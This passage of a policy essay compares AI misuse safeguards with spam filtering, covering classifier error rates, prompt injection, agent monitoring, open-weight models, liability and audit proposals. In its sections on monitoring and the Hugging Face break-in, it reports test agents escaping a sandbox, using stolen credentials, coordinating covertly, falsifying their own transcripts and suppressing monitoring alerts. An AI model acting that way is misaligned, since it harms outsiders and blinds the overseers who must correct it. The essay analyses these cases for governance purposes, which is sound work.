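This average hides large differences, as Gmail's average did with newsletters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of questions from a general chemistry test but 26 percent from an expert-level one. Larger classifiers usually made fewer of these mistakes. The newer system's probe, used alone, also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. A research chemist may therefore run into such a filter every day, even if most people never notice it.

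Catching the last few attacks on AI agents can mean flagging many harmless actions. *Parallax* (2026) describes a filter that, on its normal setting, caught 98.9 percent of attacks in a test without flagging any harmless actions. Its strictest setting caught every attack but flagged 36 percent of harmless actions. The three attacks that the normal setting missed all involved actions that could have been innocent in another context. The part of the filter that judged them lacked that context because its designers had withheld the conversation, which an attacker could have used to manipulate the filter.

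Published rates can also depend on how the researchers count. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. The defence could either block a doubtful item or refer it for review. When referrals counted as catches, it caught 94.8 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 11.7 percent of harmless items. When only blocks counted, the same test run gave 0.8 percent and 1.5 percent. A spam folder also holds items for review, but its owner can check it in a few seconds, while a company using this defence has to find someone to review the referrals.

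### When almost every request is harmless

Nearly half of all email is spam, whereas hardly anyone asks an AI model for help with a weapon. The share of items that are harmful, known as the base rate, greatly affects how often a filter's warnings are correct. Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of harmful items and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. The table shows how it would do on 10 million emails, half of them spam, and on 10 million AI requests, 100 of them dangerous.

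| | Emails | AI requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 5 million | 100 |
| Harmful items flagged | 4.75 million | 95 |
| Harmless items flagged | 5,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99.9% | 0.9% |

In both cases a flag multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by 950, which is the 95 percent detection rate divided by the 0.1 percent false positive rate. For email the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 950 to 1. For AI requests they start at 1 to 99,999 and rise to only about 1 to 105. For half of its flags to be correct, the AI filter would need a false positive rate about 100 times lower.

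Nobody knows how many AI requests are dangerous, so the figure of 100 is only an illustration. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, about half the flags would be correct. But Anthropic's published refusal rate of 0.05 percent suggests that false alarms are a real problem. At that rate, its system would refuse 5,000 of 10 million requests. If only 100 of the 10 million were dangerous, just 2 percent of the refusals would be correct even if the system caught all 100.

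How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens after a request is flagged. If the system only refuses to answer, the 10,000 false alarms mean that harmless users lose one answer in 1,000, which seems acceptable if it stops 95 dangerous requests. If an employee spends five minutes on each flag, reviewing the flags from the same 10 million requests takes about 840 hours. If the company reported every flagged user to the police, about 99 in 100 reports would concern innocent people. A filter that is accurate enough for refusing requests may therefore be far too inaccurate to justify punishing anyone.

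A second check can greatly reduce false flags. Suppose it catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests that the first check flagged and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. About 90 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so nearly half the flags are now correct, but the second check misses another five dangerous requests. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, as Anthropic's probe and classifier do.

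An AI company can also look at a whole account, much as Gmail looks at a sender's reputation. But false alarms cluster, so a toxicologist might set off the filter every day and look just like an attacker. Several flags on one account would be strong evidence of misuse if false alarms happened at random, because someone who made 100 harmless requests would then have less than a 1 in 6,000 chance of triggering three or more. An attacker can also open a new account with no history, as a spammer can register a new domain. Recording what each person asks is also more intrusive than recording which domains send spam. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that monitoring individual requests bears directly on users' privacy.

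### Mistakes that nobody reports

Gmail users can report missed spam within minutes, but a person who gets dangerous help from an AI model has good reason not to report it. Any victim may never find out that AI was involved, and the harm may come months later or not at all.

Missed spam is easier to notice than a legitimate email that was wrongly blocked. The reverse is true of AI filters, because a user with a harmless request notices a wrong refusal at once, while a missed attack can leave no trace that the company would recognise. An AI company that relies mainly on complaints will learn where its filter is too strict, but little about where it is too weak.

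Developers try to make up for this by attacking their own filters. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its paid programme combined. It compared the two on its biological weapons classifiers, using results from April to September. Such a system can find gaps before criminals do, though a well-funded attacker could presumably build one too. Tests like this measure how hard a filter is to beat, but they cannot measure what share of real misuse it catches, a figure that Google publishes for spam.

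A harmful request that an AI safety filter misses can do far more damage than a missed spam message, since one successful attack with a biological weapon could kill many people. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the filter, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once.

But one success may not be enough. Someone developing a weapon would probably need detailed answers to many questions. If each answer had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through the filter, the chance of getting all eight of eight answers on the first try would be about 4 in 100 billion. This is why Anthropic worries most about jailbreaks that work on almost any question. An attacker who has one can reuse it for each question and share it with others.

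### Monitoring agents

Two sets of incidents in 2026 exposed a simpler weakness: people can leave a filter switched off. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had a monitor for agents' written reasoning, but it was not running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That conclusion deserves some caution because OpenAI was judging its own product after the event.

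Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a mistake in setting up another company's test environment gave the models access to the internet. Unlike Gmail, which has no reason to stop filtering its users' mail, AI companies sometimes have reason to turn off their filters to learn what a model can do without them. The catch rates in research papers do not apply while the filters are off, which may be when the model is most dangerous.

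Another weakness of monitoring an agent's written reasoning is that the agent itself writes the text. The evaluation organisation METR helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to Henry, it found that agents had researched how to alter their own records and had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. These changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. Early mail servers had a similar weakness because they accepted whatever sender address a spammer typed in.

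Models may also write down less of their reasoning as they improve. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Monitors of internal activity could get around this, because they do not depend on what the model writes. They resemble a check on the IP address of a connecting computer, which is harder to fake than the address in a message. Anthropic already uses such monitors in its products, but in December 2026 its interpretability team, which Lindsey leads, judged that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had written that most existing techniques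 "struggle on today's important behaviours", as Henry quotes it, including those of agents working on long tasks.

### Models that anyone can run

All the classifiers and monitors described so far need a company to run them, and an open-weight model may not have one. Someone who downloads such a model could add a filter such as HaloGuard. A business serving the public might well do so, but a criminal would not.

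Refusal training is part of the model, so it does come with the download. But its protection is weak because a user can remove it by training the model further. Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use and found that companies already had the basic technology for 15. But these worked only if whoever ran the model cooperated, and none was adequate against a highly capable state running a model for its own purposes.

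The remaining method is to remove dangerous training data. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this in October 2026 and reduced the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, amid growing fears of AI-powered cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test of how often a model can exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the version without it solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 percent.

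Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The rest of the improvement presumably came from general skills that help with hacking, such as programming. Those skills would be hard to remove without ruining the product, because Moonshot was also advertising the model's ability to write software.

Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do, not to make its model harmless. By its own figures it succeeded, because a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent, below Moonshot's uncut version but above the one it released. The comparison also shows how little one company can achieve alone, since anyone who wanted the better hacking model could download DeepSeek's.

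Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account frank but pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it published the model, which it did on 4 November. Outsiders can now test the released model but not the uncut version, so they still have to trust Moonshot about the size of the reduction. They can also train the model on the kind of material Moonshot removed, and Moonshot cannot recall copies already downloaded.

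Spam has to pass through the recipient's mailbox provider, whoever sends it, and some harmful uses of open-weight models also have to get past a company's defenses. Gmail can block a phishing message whichever model wrote it, and a company can patch the flaw that an AI-written attack would exploit. But if someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer to plan a biological attack, no company can see the request or the answer.

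## Which AI harms companies have a reason to prevent

An AI company that can see misuse may still have little reason to pay to stop it. Mailbox providers profited from filtering spam because their own customers suffered from it, those customers could see when the filter failed, the providers could stop most of it, and a better filter won customers from rivals. The table applies these four conditions to five kinds of harm from AI. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

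| Harm | Does the paying customer suffer? | Is the failure visible? | Can the AI company stop it? | Can it do so without losing ground to rivals? | Reason to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output to a paying user | Yes | Usually | Mostly | Usually | Strong |
| Hostile instructions planted in a customer's data | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | Mostly | Fairly strong |
| Fraud against outsiders | No | Rarely | Only a little | Mostly | Weak |
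| AI-aided cyberattacks | Some do | Sometimes, often late | Partly | Partly | Mixed |
| Catastrophic misuse or loss of human control | Yes, with everyone else | Perhaps only when it is too late | Uncertain | No | Too weak for the size of the harm |

### Harm to customers

A lawyer whose chatbot invents a court case can complain, cancel and try a competitor, so AI companies compete on accuracy even without a law requiring it. They also have a commercial reason to fix some safety problems, such as agents that ignore instructions or cheat on their tasks, because these make the product worse.

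Companies have less reason to prevent a harm when users like the output that causes it. At least eight states are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The states contend that the chatbot feigns compassion while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. If they are right, users are harmed without noticing, and a company that made its chatbot less agreeable might lose them to a competitor that didn't. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

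Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for an AI to follow, is the AI problem most like spam. A hidden command might make a customer's agent forward invoices to a thief. The AI company gains by blocking the attack because the customer pays it and the thief does not.

But customers may never notice a successful attack, whereas they see the spam that gets past a filter. Limiting what the agent can read and do, or making it ask permission more often, gives the surest protection but makes the product less useful. A cautious company could therefore lose business to a rival whose agent asks permission less often, at least until the rival has a well-publicised accident.

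### Harm to everyone else

When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write to strangers, the AI company's customer is the offender. According to Paubox, the FBI put losses from AI-related scams at more than $893 million in its April 2026 annual report. Victims can seldom tell which model, if any, wrote the message, so the AI company's reputation hardly suffers. Companies close fraudsters' accounts partly because doing so costs them very little, but a fraudster can open another account or download an open-weight model.

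The incentive to prevent cyberattacks is stronger because many of the targets, such as banks and software firms, also buy AI. AI companies can also sell them defensive tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. However, the skill that lets a model find and fix flaws also lets it exploit them, and a developer that removed this skill would sell less to programmers.

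A catastrophe would hurt an AI company's own customers and staff, so every company has some reason to prevent one. Developers also have ways to reduce the risk. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from GovAI, lists data filtering, refusal training, testing before release, restricted access and monitoring.

Customers cannot protect themselves from other people's misuse of AI by choosing a careful developer. Someone who switched to an email provider with a better spam filter got less spam straight away, but a hospital that buys from the most careful AI developer is no safer from a pathogen that someone designed with a careless developer's model. Customers therefore have little reason to pay extra for safeguards against such misuse, and a developer that provides them gets only a small share of the benefit.

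In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warned that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings because investors can sue over omissions, so the warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks these outcomes are.

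### The case for defending the target

The table covers AI developers, but they may be the wrong companies to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay for AI Snake Oil gives the example of an email telling an employee to click on a link before a deadline, which is phishing only if the linked page is malicious. The model writes the email without information about that page, so a developer could stop it from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, including honest marketing and reminders of real deadlines.

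The employee's mail system can check where the link leads, and it belongs to or serves the organisation that the criminal is trying to rob. The conditions that made spam filtering worthwhile therefore hold for the company that receives the email, though not for the one whose model wrote it.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to other misuse. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about ordinary biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. They make a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also think it is much easier to identify misuse afterwards than to judge each request as it arrives, because an analyst can review hundreds of requests from one account together.

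Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many layers of defence, of which model alignment is only one. They argue that resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, "must become central".

*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) relies more heavily on private action. Stout wants defensive AI to spread across companies and eventually to individuals, and wants the government to set clear rules against particular kinds of misuse rather than supervise whole AI systems. Stout would also consider identity checks for customers who want access to the most sensitive capabilities.

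This is a convincing case for putting defences near the target, but it does not show that the market will pay for enough of them. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risk, which suggests that companies lack sufficient reason to provide it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that such defences impose a great cost on the rest of society and that developers should bear some of it.

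Some money has come from the industry. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience". This is a large gift, but the donor decides which defences to fund.

### Harms with no inbox to defend

Email providers can filter spam before it reaches users, but no company can filter engineered viruses out of the air before people breathe it. Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that AI helps biological attackers much faster than it helps defenders, because software improves quickly while physical defences take time to build. They estimate that synthesising a pathogen costs under $100,000 and report that AI models outperform experts in tests of troubleshooting laboratory work.

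Making a weapon takes much more than passing such a test. Narayanan and Kapoor stressed in 2024 that information was easy to find and the hard part was practical, such as obtaining materials and keeping cells alive. But troubleshooting advice helps with the practical part, so their point is less reassuring than it was.

A few companies could help stop a biological attacker. A firm that makes DNA to order, for example, can check what a customer wants to buy. But it would be turning away a paying customer to protect people who aren't its customers, so its position is closer to that of McColo, the hosting company that served spammers, than to Gmail's.

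*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. That seems right, since a developer can leave most of the work of preventing phishing to others but may be one of the few parties able to intervene before a biological weapon hurts anyone.

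Organisations that could defend themselves may also do so too slowly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. A power company does not want a blackout, but many households have only one electricity network, so they cannot switch to a better-defended one the way email users can switch providers.

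### Promises one company makes alone

A company can promise to take a precaution that the market doesn't reward. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Constantin reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) that Anthropic's critics cited this decision that November.

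The fourth condition in the table would predict this. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses, while the public gains little if other companies carry on. A pause by Anthropic might still have put pressure on other developers or given governments time to act, but it might equally have given the lead to a less careful company. Anthropic never paused, so nobody can tell which would have happened.

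In autumn 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing the development of the most advanced models. Weeks later the company filed to sell shares, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The essay and the filing are compatible if Amodei wants everyone to slow down together, but selling shares would give Anthropic new owners who expect it to grow.

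On 18 November, the day before the share sale, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include Lawrence Lessig, who in 2003 bet his job on a spam law, and the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart. The Center for AI Safety, which led the campaign, reported in its newsletter that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

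The share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record. It might have raised more without the statement, but public criticism did not stop investors from funding Anthropic.

Concern for reputation is also less reliable at preventing harm here than it was for spam. Anthropic's customers and investors cannot see whether its precautions would prevent a catastrophe, so they must rely on what the company and its critics tell them. This gives Anthropic a reason to appear safe, but that leads to real safety only to the extent that outsiders can tell the difference.

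### Limits that all developers would share

Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing to slow down together. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

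The suggested measure is perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A limit on how well models predict text would therefore set a minimum perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. It would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Such training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

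A better yardstick would not make an agreement enforceable. Gmail can refuse mail from senders who break its rules, but an AI developer has nothing comparable to withhold from a rival that breaks an agreement. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its plan for "pacing the frontier" combines collective action by developers with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring. An agreement among American companies would also leave out Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

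### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how a developer behaves when its AI might harm outsiders. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards to measure the full risk. Nobody told the agents to target Hugging Face. They escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach the company's servers.

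*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face believed the agents were looking for the test answers, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

In the AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected developers to avoid building the most powerful hacking tests, because a developer that found its model could be used for hacking would have to admit this when releasing it. OpenAI did test for dangerous abilities, which counts against this prediction, and the testing itself caused the harm.

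OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, product functionality or service availability, presumably meaning its own. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face. The customers known to have been harmed were therefore Hugging Face's. OpenAI still had some reason to prevent the attack, since the agents also compromised parts of its own research systems, but it had left its monitor for the agents switched off.

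After the break-in became public, OpenAI isolated its tests better, restricted internet access and added monitoring. Publicity can therefore change a company's behaviour even when its own customers are unharmed. But this attack was dramatic, and its target was a well-known company that could trace it. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

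### Whether liability can supply the missing incentive

Liability makes a company pay for harm to strangers, which gives it a financial reason to prevent that harm. It also applies to rivals under the same courts' jurisdiction, so taking precautions puts a company at less of a competitive disadvantage.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. The BBC said this appeared to be the first such suit by a state, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Huo reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that the state's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. The state claims the company's conduct is an unfair business practice and a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with rights that a community shares.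 OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block their development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). The groups' filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists other outsiders that AI agents had allegedly targeted, including a university's digital library, an Australian government health database and the Philadelphia police.

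Lawsuits should work better against AI developers than they did against spammers, who often hid or could not pay. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over its use of their books, and its insurance did not cover the full amount (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). The authors were not suing as customers, so the law can already make a developer pay outsiders a large sum.

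The law is less clear on when a developer has to pay for what someone else does with its model. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that the law had no tool for making developers bear the cost of misuse. Hadfield and Freedman are more optimistic. *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* argues that much of the framework exists, because injury law already imposes a duty of reasonable care and people are suing developers over chatbots' role in self-harm.

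The facts of a case may matter more than this general disagreement. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and investigators could trace it to OpenAI. In a phishing case, a criminal uses the developer's model to commit the fraud. The victim may not know which model wrote the email and would struggle to prove that the fraud would have failed without it. Liability is therefore likely to do least to prevent fraud, which developers already have only a weak commercial incentive to stop.

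A company cannot lose more than it has, which limits its reason to prevent the worst harms. Suppose a $2 billion precaution removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. On average, it prevents $10 billion of damage, five times its cost. But if the company is worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it sold its shares, the precaution reduces its expected liability by at most $1.5 billion. A company that considered only its own losses would not buy it, and a smaller rival would have even less reason to.

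Hadfield and Freedman therefore want mandatory minimum standards as well, partly to stop careless rivals from undercutting responsible developers. Standards can also require precautions before a disaster, whereas courts usually award damages afterwards.

Lawsuits may also discourage companies from looking for problems. Bonta cites OpenAI's published findings, including a report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A developer that never looked would have had no such report to be used against it. But Bonta is also suing over what OpenAI allegedly failed to disclose, so a win for the state could make it riskier for companies to withhold what they find. Compulsory incident reporting, which California's SB 53 already imposes in serious cases, also reduces the advantage of withholding it.

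Courts have not yet decided whether careless internal testing counts as a public nuisance or an unfair business practice, or how to count violations if it does. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total penalty would be $400,000, a very small amount for OpenAI. If it counted one violation by each entity for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and those orders could matter more than the penalty.

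California's unfair competition law allows private plaintiffs such as the nonprofits to sue only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The attorney general does not have to meet this condition. If the nonprofits cannot meet it, the court may never consider whether the five companies' precautions are good enough.

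## Proposals that combine private safety checks with public law

Several proposals try to fill the gaps left by lawsuits and voluntary promises. Government would set a safety goal, and private bodies would check whether AI developers meet it. Spam filtering never had such a check, because mailbox providers judged their own filters.

### Checks that developers must buy

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. They thought governments lacked the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, but did not want industry to settle questions about public values. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a system that works like this:

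1. The government sets the result it wants. This can be a number, such as how often a bank's AI approves fraudulent payments, or a principle, such as a reasonably low accident rate for driverless cars.
2. Private firms apply for a licence to regulate, and have to show that their methods achieve that result.
3. The government requires AI companies to buy regulation from one of the licensed firms.
4. The private regulator writes rules, monitors its clients and penalises violations.
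5. The government audits the private regulators and can withdraw the licence of one that misses the goal.

The AI company pays its regulator and can switch to another, but it cannot go without one. Competition is supposed to make regulation cheaper and technically better, while the licence stops regulators from competing by being lenient. A private bank regulator might, for example, build software that automatically samples its clients' transactions. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments would build such tools themselves. They also propose that independent firms take over some of the safety work that AI developers now do in-house, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses.

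No country regulates AI this way yet, but the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would displace some state AI laws, comes close. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, traces the bill's approach to Hadfield and Clark. The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations, which would serve as the private regulators.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier would see the developer's unredacted records and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a softer version first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was enough. If the verifier thought a model posed an imminent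 catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems in writing.

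Victims of a catastrophe who sued the verifier would, to win, need "clear and convincing" evidence of wilful misconduct, a higher standard than most civil cases require. A verifier that had followed the rules could not be liable. A verifier could therefore lose its licence for carelessness, but would not have to compensate anyone.

OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. King reports that Charlie Bullock, who had criticised the June draft, called its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

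King supports the bill but points out two gaps. First, a company would need a verifier only if it exceeded both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a research company could spend far more than $10 billion on AI and be exempt because it had nothing to sell yet. Second, the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold for a "frontier" model but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law would not cover those models.

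### Checks that developers may choose

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes rewarding developers for certification instead of making it compulsory. The government would authorise several private bodies, and developers could ask one of them to certify that they meet a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for harm caused by a customer's misuse of its models. If a fraudster used a certified developer's chatbot to rob a pensioner, for example, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the developer.

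The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law, or developers that had been reckless or deceitful. The private body could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the government could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations. Developers would presumably pay for certification, as they would under a regulatory market.

Ball would certify the whole company rather than each model because models change too quickly, sometimes with updates almost every week. Developers could decline to take part and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits. The private bodies would therefore have to make certification worth the trouble for developers, which limits how strict the bodies could be.

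California came close to adopting a version of this idea. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill as it stood in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general approve private certifiers for three years at a time. If someone sued a certified developer over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, though the victim could have presented evidence that it had not. This protection was weaker than Ball's, which would stop the claim altogether.

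Legislators later dropped the presumption, and then dropped a proposed state commission to oversee the system. The much more modest bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 requires a state agency to publish, by the start of 2028, criteria for approving independent verification organisations, but developers do not have to use one.

Under the law, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may charge the developer a normal market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, taking account of problems such as incompetence, conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. The law does not list approving a system that later hurts someone, although that might count as evidence of incompetence. If a victim sues the developer, the court can consider an audit that followed the state's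 standards, but the audit does not decide the case.

Without the presumption, developers have little reason to volunteer for an audit. A good audit might impress customers or help the developer in court, but a bad one could help its opponent. The law may matter more as preparation for a compulsory system, because California will have approved some verifiers by the time anyone requires developers to hire them.

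A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may do the audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not check the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, warning that California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

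The idea of independent verification owes much to Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for it. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal. In November, Newsom published a plan to implement the state's new AI laws, and Fathom (2026) said the plan reflected many of its recommendations. The same few people and organisations are behind several of these designs, so agreement among the designs is weak evidence that they would work.

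### Insurance

Insurers can reward safety without the government having to license the inspectors. The developer buys cover against claims, and the insurer charges less if its inspectors find good precautions. Suppose an insurer estimates a 2 percent chance each year of a $100 million claim. It needs to charge at least $2 million a year. If a safeguard halves the chance, the insurer can charge $1 million a year less, so the developer saves money if the safeguard costs less than that.

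An insurer that misjudges the risk has to pay the victims, up to the policy limit, so it has a stronger reason to be careful than a verifier has under the FRONTIER Act. The insurer can also raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy. Industrial insurers have long worked this way. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured because it lost money when they exploded.

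But insurance only makes developers pay for harms they are already legally liable for. If victims cannot trace a fraud to a particular model, the developer faces no claim, so its premium will not reflect the harm. Ball's proposal would have a similar effect, since a developer that nobody can sue over customers' misuse has no reason to insure against it.

Insurance also works badly for the largest disasters. Insurers price fire and car accident coverage using many past claims, but they have no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Anthropic warned investors in October that catastrophic AI losses could exceed what insurers were able to cover.

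The market for AI insurance is still new. In 2025 the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began offering together a safety standard, audits and insurance for AI agents, while some large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from their policies. Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act requires developers to buy insurance.

### What the designs take from spam filtering

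Each design keeps some part of the arrangement that let private companies deal with spam, and adds something that mailbox providers never faced.

| Design | What it copies | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Private firms choose the methods | A licence and a public goal |
| FRONTIER Act | Legal protection for private judgement | A licence, a public goal and compulsory checks |
| Ball's certification | Legal protection for the company that runs the safeguards | A licence for the certifier, and a standard the company must meet |
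| SB 813 | Voluntary checks, with company engineers helping to shape the standards | State approval of verifiers and published criteria |
| Insurance | A private company sets conditions for its service, as Gmail does for bulk senders | A checker that pays for its mistakes |

Section 230(c)(2) protects mailbox providers that block too much, whereas Ball's proposal would protect AI developers that block too little, and the FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers that approve too much. Mailbox providers could still lose customers, but when an AI model harms people who aren't its developer's customers, lawsuits are one of the few financial reasons for the developer to be careful. Certification would have to give developers a stronger reason to be careful than lawsuits do.

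### Who pays the checker

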